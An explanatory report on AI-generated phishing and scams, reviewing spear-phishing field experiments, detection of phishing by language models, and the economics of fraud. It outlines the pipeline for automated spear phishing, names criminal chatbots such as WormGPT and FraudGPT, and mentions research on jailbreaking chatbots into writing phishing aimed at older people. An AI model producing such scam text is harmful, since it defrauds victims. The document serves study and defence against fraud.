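# AI-Generated Phishing and Scams, and Why Legal Responsibility for Automated Agents Matters to Fraud

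## What phishing and scams are, and how language models came into them

AI-generated phishing and scams are frauds in which a language model, an AI system that produces text in response to text, writes some or all of what the victim reads. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Fraud was among the first harmful uses of language models because much of a scammer's work is writing persuasive messages to strangers. Lawful businesses use the same systems to answer customers, and courts and regulators have begun to settle who is liable when those answers are false. The two subjects are linked by the question of whether this liability holds businesses back while leaving scammers free.

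*ScamGPT*, a primer on AI and fraud by Swartz, Marwick and Larson, defines a scam as a fraud that deceives the victim into willingly sending money or sharing personal information. Tricking someone into typing their password on a fake page is therefore a scam, whereas guessing the password is theft, because the victim didn't willingly share it.

### Five common kinds

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link, give up credentials such as a password, or send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly count of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, defines it more narrowly as unsolicited emails, texts and calls that claim to come from a legitimate company and ask for personal, financial or login details. Swartz and colleagues describe a fictional but ordinary case in which Maria, 28, gets an email that looks like PayPal's, warning that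 someone is trying to get into her account. The "Change your password" button leads to a copy of PayPal's site, where she types in her login, and about $800 goes missing.

Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient, using facts about that person. In 2014, hackers tied to the North Korean government spear phished executives at Sony and gained access to sensitive company data. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) cites estimates that the attack caused $70 million to $100 million in damage. Research on each target takes time, so attackers long had to choose between phishing that was cheap but ineffective and phishing that was effective but expensive (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*).

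In business email compromise, the criminal poses as a boss, supplier or other known contact and sends a routine-looking request for payment. Lilah Jones, a sales professional at Google, was three days from closing on a house near Chicago when she received an email, apparently from her title company, with instructions for wiring the down payment. She called the company to check, heard nothing back by the end of the day, and wired $130,000 to a scammer. Spear phishing is often an early step in this kind of fraud. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* explains that it can give criminals access to accounts and calendars that show them whom to imitate and when.

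In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment. These scams are commonly called "pig butchering", a term that Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues avoid in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* because it dehumanises the victims. They collected real messages from people who had lost money this way. In an opening message, the scammer asks whether this is Mary's number and apologises for the mistake. In later ones, the scammer reminds the victim to eat lunch on time. Near the end, a victim writes that they have deposited 80,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and can't afford the last 40,000, then sends another message that reads "hello?"

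Advance-fee fraud is an older and simpler scam in which the victim pays something now in the hope of receiving something much larger, and gets little or nothing. Its best-known form is an email from someone claiming to be the son of a late Nigerian king and asking for help. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) recall it as a punchline on late-night television.

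These scams overlap. Romance-baiting often ends as advance-fee fraud, with the scammers demanding "fees" before they will release the victim's balance on the fake trading platform. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a romance-baiting case could count toward the total for either investment fraud or confidence and romance fraud. For 2025 the FBI recorded losses of $8.6 billion under investment fraud, $929 million under confidence and romance fraud, and $3 billion under business email compromise.

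### The work in a scam

A scam breaks down into five tasks, and a system that produces text helps with some of them far more than with others.

| Task | What it takes | Mostly writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Personal data, contact lists, reading people's profiles | No, though a model can read and summarise the data |
| First contact | An opening message, plus accounts, phone numbers and a way to send in bulk | The message is; the delivery is not |
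| Conversation | Replies over hours, weeks or months, in a consistent character | Yes |
| Taking the money | A fake login page or investment site, a well-timed demand, pressure | Partly |
| Laundering it | Bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, chains of transfers | No |

Scammers can get most of the other things they need from ordinary businesses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on text-based scams lists data brokers and social media companies for personal information, hosting providers for fake pages, bulk-texting services for sending messages, and domain registrars for web addresses that look genuine. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a replica investment site, including source code, cost only a little over $200 on the Chinese marketplace Taobao.

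Some scams require more conversation than others. A phishing email may require none, since one message and one click can be enough. Heiding and colleagues divide phishing into collecting targets, collecting information about them, creating the emails, sending them, and checking and improving the results. They argue that language models can automate every phase. This claim is about the labour involved. A program can operate a bulk mailer, but someone still has to obtain the mailer and the domain name.

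Romance-baiting is at the other extreme. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff only made contact and kept up scripted text conversations. The other 13% extracted the money, laundered it, and handled technology and management. Scripted chat is close to what language models do best, but insiders consistently said that syndicates keep the extraction for their most skilled people.

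### What a language model does

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the text so far. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, stay in character and hold a conversation over many turns. A user can then ask for a courteous note in Portuguese from a bank to a customer who has just moved house, and have it within seconds. The basic training rewards text that fits what came before. Such text is usually fluent and often true, but a model can also produce a confident falsehood, called a hallucination.

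Language models write fluently, which removed a warning sign that people had relied on for years. Ethel, 80, another fictional victim in Swartz and colleagues, has always checked her email for bad grammar and broken logos. She pays $5,000 in fake Best Buy invoices because they have neither. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warned that generative AI can correct human errors that would otherwise reveal a fraud. The FBI also noted that AI translation lets criminals abroad write to Americans with fewer grammar and spelling mistakes. Models can translate into Arabic, Spanish or Cantonese too, so a scam crew no longer needs staff who speak the victim's language.

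In 2012, however, the researcher Cormac Herley suggested that the absurdity of some scam emails was useful to scammers. As Schneier and Raghavan retell the argument, an obvious scam drives off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends no time on people who would have backed out when asked to wire money. On that account, bad prose was partly a way to save labour, and scammers have less reason to use it once a machine can handle the conversations.

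Some new signs have appeared. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, found fraudulent cryptocurrency pages that still contained the model's apology, including the words "as an AI language model". A scammer who proofreads will remove that. Heiding and colleagues argue that only the sender's intent separates phishing from honest email. This is slightly overstated, since the sender's address and the link's destination usually differ too, but the prose alone now gives readers little evidence of fraud.

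### From warnings to criminal use

Researchers anticipated AI-generated phishing well before the tools were good enough. A widely cited 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, warned of automated messages tailored to each target and written in the style of the target's friends or colleagues, at a scale no human staff could match. There was little evidence at the time. A system called SNAP_R could write phishing tweets six times faster than a person and got a similar click rate in a small experiment, but Hazell notes that building it took considerable expertise and that it could produce only basic tweets.

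ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 removed the need for that expertise. Within months, the security company Darktrace reported a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" (attacks that manipulate people) among its customers between January and February 2023, and attributed it to chatbots. This is weak evidence because it covers two months of one vendor's data, and the rise coincided with ChatGPT's spread but may have had other causes.

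Hazell's own demonstration, also from 2023, is more solid because its claim is more modest. Hazell used a short program to collect the Wikipedia page of every British member of Parliament elected in 2019, turned the pages into biographies with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then generated a personalized email for each of the more than 600 politicians. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with the stronger GPT-4. The work took a few hours, and Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity.

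The samples also show how quickly quality was improving. GPT-3, the oldest model in the comparison, wrote a stiff, generic note about the British economy. GPT-4 posed as a constituent, mentioned that the member came from a trade-union family, and asked for comments on an attached report about local inequality. Hazell conceded that parts of the emails were exaggerated or contrived. The paper describes generating the emails, not sending them, so it provides evidence about price and fluency but not about whether any member would have opened the attachment.

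Criminals soon had their own chatbots. Swartz and colleagues describe WormGPT and FraudGPT as grey-market products that lack the safeguards of commercial models and can write both a phishing email and the code for the fake login page behind it. Ordinary commercial chatbots may have mattered more. When Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, all 34 insiders they interviewed reported that their operations used ChatGPT in daily work.

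Forecasts from this period differed. In April 2023, Schneier and Raghavan argued that phishing emails were the wrong thing to worry about. Scams run by people, they said, draw more replies than the scammers have the labour to handle, but with a language model, one scammer with a laptop could hold hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, in any language. Schneier also studied the emails themselves in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), which compared machine-written phishing with human-written phishing. After further click-rate experiments, three of its five authors predicted in 2024 that phishing would grow drastically in both quantity and quality. Attackers had needed to choose between cheap mass mailings and more effective personal emails, they reasoned, but if software does the research and writing, the two cost about the same.

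By August 2026, many kinds of scams using language models were easy to find. Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*, quotes OpenAI on a Cambodia-based network that had used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams, and to impersonate police officers demanding fines. Its members also generated images of forged passports and legal notices. In OpenAI's description, people still ran the personas, so the network seems closer to a group using a very good writing tool than to a lone scammer with a thousand chatbots.

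### The asymmetry claim

Schneier and Raghavan also wrote that hallucination is a problem for most practical uses of a language model but a feature for a scam, because a scammer wants a model that will answer anything with confidence. Later models hallucinate less, but errors still matter less in a scam than in most other uses. Cory Doctorow, on his blog Pluralistic (2023), sorted uses of AI in a related way, by how much customers will pay and how perfect the product has to be. A scam can tolerate many mistakes because a chatbot that blunders loses only one prospect.

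Those arguments are about reliability, whereas the asymmetry claim is about who is responsible when AI makes mistakes. According to this claim, the technology favours scammers because businesses hesitate to replace staff with AI when they must answer for its errors, and scammers do not have to answer for them. The argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other.

One claim is that accountability restrains businesses, which is true only if liability changes their decisions. Some accountability does exist. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares, and *Chatbots in consumer finance*, by the American regulator CFPB, holds that chatbots must obey the same consumer laws as the processes they replace. But a company can be liable and go ahead anyway if it expects to pay less in claims than it saves in wages. It can also hold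 back for reasons unrelated to the law, such as annoyed customers or a product that does not work.

The other claim is that accountability does not restrain scammers. Their messages are meant to deceive, and a victim who wants compensation must first identify the sender, who is often in another country. This claim is weaker if "accountability" means more than lawsuits. Scammers can also go to prison, and they depend on banks, telephone companies and AI providers that can refuse to serve them.

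## Automated phishing emails: how they are made and how often people click

Phishing is the easiest kind of fraud to test a language model on, because researchers can send harmless imitations and measure the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead asked volunteers to rate how suspicious emails looked, citing ethical concerns about testing the emails on the people they targeted. But the volunteers knew there was something to judge, unlike people going through their inboxes. The experiments that follow all sent real emails.

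### From a name to a message

Automated spear phishing has three stages. Software first collects public facts about the target from sources such as a staff page, a conference programme or a personal website. A language model then condenses the relevant facts into a short profile of the person's job, interests and colleagues. Finally, a model writes an email that suits the profile and appears to come from someone the target might hear from.

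*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) includes an email that the team's software wrote, addressed to one of its own researchers. The email mentions the researcher's recent paper on language models and phishing, proposes a collaboration on AI-enabled threats, and gives a deadline for applying. It is a few sentences long, and an academic could easily receive a genuine email like it.

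Skilled phishers already do the same things by hand. Automation can fail when building the profile, because the software may find someone else with the same name or find almost nothing. In this experiment, the profile was accurate and sufficient for 88% of targets. For another 8%, the software found the right person but little useful information, and for 4% it described the wrong person. Participants had already told the researchers their university and field of work, so a criminal with only a list of addresses would probably do somewhat worse.

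### The field experiment in Braunschweig

The largest test of personalised phishing so far involved 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, in Germany, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, from TU Berlin, Ruhr University Bochum and the French institute Inria, presented the experiment in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

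The researchers started with only email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them, just over half. Of those employees, 3,310 received spear phishing emails written by a model, 100 received spear phishing emails written by a person, and 600 received a generic email. The other 3,731 employees all received generic emails. Each generic email was either a password-reset notice written by a person or a model-written invitation to a survey about internal communication.

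A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 personal emails, spending five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing, for a total of nearly 12 hours. The automated system produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, at an estimated cost of $120, or about three cents each. The estimate covers web searches and computing but not the labour of building the system. Whether such a campaign breaks even depends on how much a click is worth.

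| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks as a share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, model-written | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, human-written | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, model-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The researchers' own headline figure for model-written spear phishing is 10.0% because they divided by emails sent, whereas they divided by emails delivered for the other three figures. The inconsistency makes little difference to the result.

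The human-written emails did far better than the automated ones. With only 99 delivered, the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10%. The paper treats 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models might achieve. That seems too strong, since an attacker who spent an hour on each target instead of seven minutes might do better.

### How much personalisation adds

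Summaries of this experiment disagree about how much personalisation raised click rates. Czybik and colleagues report a factor of 2.74, which compares all the spear phishing, including 99 human-written emails, with all the generic phishing (10.8% against 3.9%). The abstract rounds this to "almost triples". *AI Goes Phishing*, a notice from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, gives a factor of 2.4 for AI-generated spear phishing over generic phishing. BIFOLD doesn't show a calculation, but the figure matches the 10.0% click rate for AI-generated spear phishing divided by the 4.1% for human-written generic emails. In the paper, 2.4 is the factor by which human-written spear phishing outperformed the automated kind.

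Comparing only people who had public information gives a better estimate of the effect of personalisation than either figure. Most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who may differ in other ways. For example, some of their accounts may have been dormant. The researchers anticipated this problem, so they sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of those 600, 32 clicked, or 5.3% of emails sent, against 10.0% for automated spear phishing.

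On that comparison, personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.9. The estimate depends on only 32 clicks, so anything from about 1.3 to 2.7 is compatible with the data. It also includes the effect of subject matter, because the personalised emails were mostly conference invitations, seminar announcements and offers to collaborate, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. Some people may have clicked because an invitation is more appealing than a password reset, whether or not it mentioned their work.

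More information about a target did not make people more likely to click. The researchers split the targets into three groups by the length of the profile the model had written about them. The click rate was 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for those with medium profiles, and 6.3% for those with the longest.

Czybik and colleagues looked for an explanation in the emails. When the model had only a few facts, it tended to use them directly. With a long profile, it paraphrased more and strayed further from the person's work, which made the email vaguer. But the measured differences are small. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in shorter ones, which seems unlikely to have halved the click rate on its own. People with a large public presence may also get more unsolicited invitations and have more practice at ignoring them. They clicked slightly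 less on the model-written generic email too, but the numbers are too small to confirm this explanation.

### What the Braunschweig figures leave out

The researchers regard their click rates as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, for several reasons. A week before the first phishing email, the university told staff that an exercise was coming, sent them training material and instructed them to delete suspicious emails without clicking. Many had been through similar exercises before, and two in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. The researchers also used small open models that they could run on their own hardware, although ChatGPT wrote better profiles in a brief trial with a few consenting people.

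However, the university put the sending server on its spam filter's whitelist, a list of senders whose mail the filter lets through. Real phishers don't get this help, so some of their emails never reach anyone who could click. The researchers also read every automatically generated message before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content.

The experiment counted clicks, which do not necessarily lead to losses. Anyone who clicked reached a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise, so the experiment did not measure how many people would have typed a password into a real phishing page, or how many would have noticed something wrong and closed it.

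The study also provides little evidence about why people clicked, because only 19 people completed the follow-up survey. The 11 respondents who had received automated spear phishing emails tended to find them plausible and to feel little pressure, which suggests that the common advice to watch for urgency may not help much against such emails. But with so few answers, all from people who chose to respond, this is closer to anecdote than to a finding.

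### Smaller experiments with higher click rates

Heiding and colleagues have run two experiments on volunteers at universities. In the 2023 study, Heiding and colleagues sent 112 people emails about Starbucks, a company that many participants had mentioned in a sign-up survey. Everyone in a group got the same email, so the experiment tested the writing more than the personalisation. The researchers reported the click rates as ranges:

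- 19–28% for an ordinary phishing email
- 30–44% for one written by GPT-4
- 69–79% for one written by people using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible, relevant and familiar
- 43–81% for one written by GPT-4 with guidance from those rules

At that point, people were clearly better than the model working alone.

In late 2024, the team ran a follow-up that automated the research as well as the writing. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports on 101 participants divided into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam (the control), 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails when people could correct the software's research and writing before sending.

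Human help made almost no difference to the click rate. People edited the text of about half the emails, usually by changing a word or two, and chance alone could produce a much larger gap than the one between 54% and 56% in groups of about 25. Checking and editing took under three minutes per email, compared with about 34 minutes per target when the researchers did all the work by hand for four targets. The automated process cost about four cents per email, close to the Braunschweig figure even though it used commercial models.

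The tie between the software and the experts is the most quoted result, but it is easy to misread. The experiment compared individual emails by a machine with one well-designed mass email by people, so it did not test the software against an expert who had researched each target. According to Heiding and colleagues, the experts' email came from a fictional researcher and invited students from any academic background to join interdisciplinary projects. The automated emails referred to each person's own work. In Braunschweig, where a person tailored each email, that person won easily.

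A formatting error also made the link display differently from what the researchers intended in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of those 11 recipients, 72% clicked, which implies that about 38% of the other 13 did. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but the 54% click rate for human experts is a weak benchmark either way.

Heiding and colleagues describe the change since 2023 as a significant improvement in AI models' ability to deceive. Models did improve a great deal over that period, but the two experiments are a poor measure of how much, because the model, the participants and the subject of the emails all changed. The click rate for human-written emails also fell from at least 69% to 54%, which is part of the reason the AI-generated emails caught up.

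### Why 54% and 10% can both be right

A click rate depends on the recipients as well as the email. The two experiments differed in almost every way that should affect it.

Recruitment is probably the most important difference between the two studies. Heiding's participants signed up through flyers and university mailing lists, in return for a $5 gift card or donation. The researchers told them to expect marketing emails targeted using the information they gave, so an email about their field of study was more or less what they had agreed to receive. The Braunschweig staff never signed up, and their employer had just told them not to click on anything suspicious.

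The volunteers also clicked more on ordinary phishing: 12% of their control group clicked, against about 5% of comparable staff in Braunschweig. Compared with these baselines, automated spear phishing raised the click rate nearly fivefold in the volunteer experiment and nearly twofold in Braunschweig. The two results differ much less by this measure than in their raw click rates of 54% and 10%, although the volunteer baseline is based on only three clicks.

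The setting and the tools also differed. An offer of research work would appeal much more to a student looking for it than to a payroll administrator, and one participant explained that they were job-hunting and had a background in biomechanics. Heiding's team also used commercial models, GPT-4o for the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing, and knew each person's field in advance.

The automated group had about 26 people, so a single extra click raises its click rate by four percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 71%. The 54% figure is therefore a rough estimate, but the group's small size is not enough to make a true rate of 10% plausible.

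It is also unclear how many of the volunteers saw the emails. Heiding and colleagues report that only 60 of the 101 were active, meaning they clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. They suggest the true click rates may be higher, since some people may not have checked their email. This is plausible, but dividing the clicks by 60 would overcorrect, because it would leave out anyone who read the email, ignored it and forgot about the gift card.

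Even large experiments produce different click rates when their settings differ. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Weinz and colleagues that covered more than 36,000 people at several organisations. Its model-written emails were not personalised, yet some click rates exceeded 30%, particularly at smaller companies. For staff at a large organisation with regular training, 10% is a better guide than 54%. The 54% figure is more informative about people who are expecting that kind of message, and a scammer who knows what someone is waiting for can sometimes send a message that fits.

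### A test on older volunteers

*We set out to craft a phishing scam* (Reuters, 2025) describes a test on 108 older volunteers, recruited through a large seniors' community and a computer club in California. Reporters got chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. Heiding then sent each volunteer up to three of them.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 268 emails drew clicks from 12 of the 108 older volunteers, or about 11% of people and 4.5% of emails. Reuters compared its result with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their own employees with 5.8% of the test emails they sent. That figure is per email, so the comparable number is 4.5%, and by that measure the older volunteers did no worse than office workers.

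The two accounts also differ on which way the result is biased. Reuters notes that choosing the most persuasive emails may have raised the click rate. Heiding and Lermen think the test may understate the danger, since people who know they are in an email study and get several emails in a few days may be more careful than usual. Both effects are plausible, and the test does not show which was larger.

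The test showed that ordinary chatbots could write phishing emails that some older people would click on. It had no control group and no emails written by people, so it can't show that AI made the emails more effective. It was also too small to rank the chatbots. Emails from Meta's chatbot drew eight of the 12 clicks, but the test used only nine emails, and one good idea for an email could account for most of those eight.

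Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, was one of those who clicked. His email offered a discount programme for seniors. He told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount and couldn't explain why he had clicked. The previous Christmas, he had given his credit card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed delivery fees, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

### Whether models and filters can catch these emails

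Language models that write phishing emails can also be used to detect them. In 2023, Heiding and colleagues showed 20 emails to four models. When they asked Claude, the best of the four, what each email was for, it identified the malicious purpose in only one of the four emails written by GPT-4. When they asked how likely each email was to be suspicious, it flagged all four. The published version, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024), describes these numbers as only an indication, which is fair because each email counts for 25 percentage points.

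The later study used 381 emails, 363 of them phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked two models to score each email for suspicion and counted any score above 50% as a detection.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, from the experiment | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented targets | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on the model that wrote them |
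| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails overall, while GPT-4o, also a leading model at the time, caught only about a quarter. All the emails Claude missed were ordinary phishing emails, which the researchers had expected it to detect easily. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model.

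The 97% figure needs some caution because more than 80% of the phishing emails came from the researchers' own software, which used the same instruction template throughout, so detecting one may have been much like detecting another. The models could also see the sender's address, and Claude often gave it as a reason for suspicion. The sender was also what participants who distrusted the emails mentioned most often. A phishing email sent from a colleague's hijacked account would lack that clue.

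The bigger problem is that the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter is only usable if it rarely blocks genuine mail, because most people receive far more of it than phishing. Claude flagged none of the 18, but its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%. At that rate, someone who gets 100 genuine emails a day would lose about 15 of them. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too unbalanced to support claims about email filtering in general. They also report that asking directly whether an email was suspicious did not increase false alarms, but it did for Mistral's model, which produced a great many.

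When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial spam filter and security system in Braunschweig on their emails, it flagged one out of 3,949. The whitelisting in the main experiment therefore probably made less difference than it first appears to, at least for this filter. The researchers note that the names of their invented senders would have made the campaign recognisable once somebody had noticed it. This would have given some protection to later recipients, but not to the first ones.

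This result doesn't contradict Claude's 97%. A commercial filter has to process all of an organisation's mail while blocking almost nothing genuine, whereas Claude was asked directly about one email at a time. The emails were also different, and neither team tested a language model as a detector on the Braunschweig emails. Both models in the detection test are now old. A current one might do considerably better, but that would need testing on a realistic volume of genuine mail.

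Heiding and Lermen doubt that reading the text can ever be enough, partly because attackers have access to the same models as defenders. They would rather have email systems verify who sent a message, and require people to prove their identity before buying a domain name. Czybik and colleagues assume that some people will always click, so they recommend measures that limit the damage, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login so that a stolen password alone does not give access to an account.

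## The arithmetic of a scam: labour, response rates and profit

A scam's profit depends partly on what it costs to deal with the people who respond, most of whom never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out how that cost shapes the letters scammers write.

Advance-fee letters were puzzling because they seemed designed to fail. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% placed the money in Nigeria and another 34% placed it in a different West African country. By 2011, Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria", so a less notorious country would surely have drawn more replies.

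Herley answered that extra replies can cost more than they earn, because sending an email is almost free but answering people who later back out takes work.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a scammer contacts N people. A share d of them are viable, meaning that they would end up sending money if the scammer worked on them. The letter draws replies from a share t of the viable people and a share f of everyone else, and the scammer answers every reply. Each viable respondent brings a net gain of G, which is the payment minus the work of getting it. Each non-viable respondent wastes labour worth C. Then:

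profit = dtNG − (1 − d)fNC

The scam makes money when the gains, dtNG, exceed the wasted labour, (1 − d)fNC. Dividing both by dfNG gives the break-even condition:

t/f > ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)

The ratio t/f measures how selective the letter is. At a ratio of 100, viable people are 100 times as likely to reply as everyone else. The right-hand side is how selective the letter needs to be, which rises when victims are rare or conversation is expensive and falls when each victim pays more.

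For example, suppose one person in 10,000 is viable and each victim is worth $2,000. If a fruitless conversation costs $20, t/f has to be about 100 for the scammer to break even. If it costs $0.20, t/f only has to be about 1, which means the scammer could break even with a letter that viable people were no more likely to answer than anyone else.

The table compares two letters, each sent to a million people, of whom 100 are viable. The response rates are invented.

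| | Plausible letter | Absurd letter |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people who reply | 50% (50 people) | 20% (20 people) |
| Other people who reply | 2% (about 20,000) | 0.05% (about 500) |
| t/f | 25 | 400 |
| Profit at $20 per fruitless conversation | −$300,000 | $30,000 |
| Profit at $0.20 per fruitless conversation | $96,000 | $39,900 |

When each respondent costs the scammer $20 to handle, the plausible letter finds more victims than the absurd one but loses a lot of money on respondents who don't pay. At $0.20 each, the scammer can afford sceptical respondents, and the absurd letter only drives away people who would have paid.

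A scammer who wants the highest profit would keep making the letter more believable as long as the extra replies bring in more money than they cost. With these numbers, one more victim covers the cost of 100 fruitless conversations at $20 each, or 10,000 at $0.20.

Herley expresses this as a condition on the slope of the curve that relates t to f, and illustrates it with a scammer who can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. On that curve, the most profitable strategy reaches about 5% of viable people when a conversation costs $20, and about 82% when it costs $0.20. The lower cost alone produces 16 times as many victims. But at $0.20 the scammer also talks to 18% of non-viable people, far more than would be likely to answer a mass email, so the example is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

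*Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a reply to Herley, objects that Herley's paper has no data on which letters succeed. That paper counts the letters scammers send, and most of those could come from beginners who copy a familiar format because they can't afford anything better. This is a fair objection to Herley's explanation of the Nigerian letters, but the break-even condition would hold even if no scammer had ever chosen an absurd letter on purpose.

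### When conversation costs cents

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten language models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee, or half of it in advance. The same models played the buyers. Running both sides of 1,200 conversations cost about $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. Counting only the seller's side, the four cheapest models cost less than half a cent per payment received. Among the models that received any money, Claude Opus 5.5 was paid least often and cost about 13 cents per payment.

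At 1.5 cents per conversation, a scammer charging $70 needs one payer in about 4,700 conversations to cover the cost of the text. At $20 per conversation, the scammer would need one payer in every three or four. Cheap conversation therefore helps small scams most, because the payments they bring in could never have covered much human attention.

The payments in Squire's simulation are weak evidence of how real people would behave, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture and pay once their conditions were met. The costs are more informative, but they apply to short chats, and the typical successful one took three turns. A romance-baiting scam lasts for weeks and would use much more text. It also currently takes much more labour. In the division Gressel and colleagues describe, scripted chat occupies about 87% of the workforce, and most of that labour falls under the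 cost that Herley calls C.

Spending less on each target also makes a scammer with little money less likely to go broke before finding a victim. Herley imagines a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each target and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success each time. Even if victims pay enough to make this profitable on average, the scammer has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $0.20 per target, the same budget covers 50,000 attempts, and the risk of finding nobody practically disappears.

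Language models may also increase the share of people who are viable victims. Schneier and Raghavan argue that many more people would fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than would believe a Nigerian king wants to give them a fortune. If the share rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the selectivity required at $20 per conversation would drop from 100 to 10. Unlike the fall in the cost of text, this increase depends on how well models persuade real victims over a long conversation.

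### How much a click has to be worth

The same kind of arithmetic can show when personalised phishing is worthwhile. In the Braunschweig field experiment, Czybik and colleagues spent about $0.03 on each model-written spear phishing email and seven minutes on each human-written one. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, which is not from the study, seven minutes of labour costs $2.33.

| Email | Cost per email | Clicks per 100 delivered | Cost per click |
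|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Close to zero | 3.9 | Close to zero |
| Personalised by a model | $0.03 | 10.4 | $0.29 |
| Personalised by a person | $2.33 | 24.2 | $9.60 |

Using a model to personalise 100 emails costs $3 and brings 6.5 more clicks than sending generic ones, so it pays once a click is worth about $0.50. The threshold is about $0.64 with a fairer comparison group, the 600 people who received generic emails although public information about them was available.

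Having a person write the 100 emails costs another $230 and brings about 14 more clicks, so it is more profitable than using the model only when a click is worth more than about $17. This threshold is much less certain because only 99 human-written emails arrived. Across the plausible range of click rates, it varies from about $10 to $35. It also falls to about $4.40 if the writer earns $5.47 an hour, the Russian average wage that Heiding and colleagues use.

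Without a language model, personalising by hand would have been more profitable than generic mail once a click was worth about $11.50. The model makes personalisation profitable for scams that earn much less per click, and slightly narrows the range of click values at which human work pays.

These thresholds assume that the scammer has a fixed list of targets and only has to choose how to treat each one. A scammer with an endless supply of addresses would care more about the cost per click, which is over 30 times lower with the model. Human work makes most sense when the list is short and each person on it is valuable. Heiding and colleagues give the example of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, whom hackers spear phished for political ends.

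### Estimates of profit from automated phishing

Heiding and colleagues used the click rates from their volunteer experiment to estimate what phishing earns per hour. They assumed that each successful attack brings in $136, an industry estimate, and that an email takes a human expert 30 minutes but one minute with full automation. They found no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to money, so they used marketing data instead. On a typical site, between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks become sales, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%.

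They then subtracted what the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job. The table shows the results at Russian wages, along with the value of a click that each assumption implies.

| Share of clicks that pay | Value of a click | Hourly profit, human expert | Hourly profit, automated | Targets needed to recover the cost of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.82 | −$4.60 | $17.90 | 54,123 |
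| 2.35% | $3.20 | −$2.00 | $94.80 | 10,213 |
| 7.9% | $10.74 | $6.10 | $338.60 | 2,859 |

At American wages, human experts lose money in all three cases, and automation loses money in the lowest.

The best-known claim from this analysis is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The reduction in costs is smaller. The analysis's inputs imply that automation makes each email about 20 times cheaper at Russian wages and about 28 times cheaper at American ones. This fits an earlier article by Heiding and colleagues, which put the saving at more than 95%.

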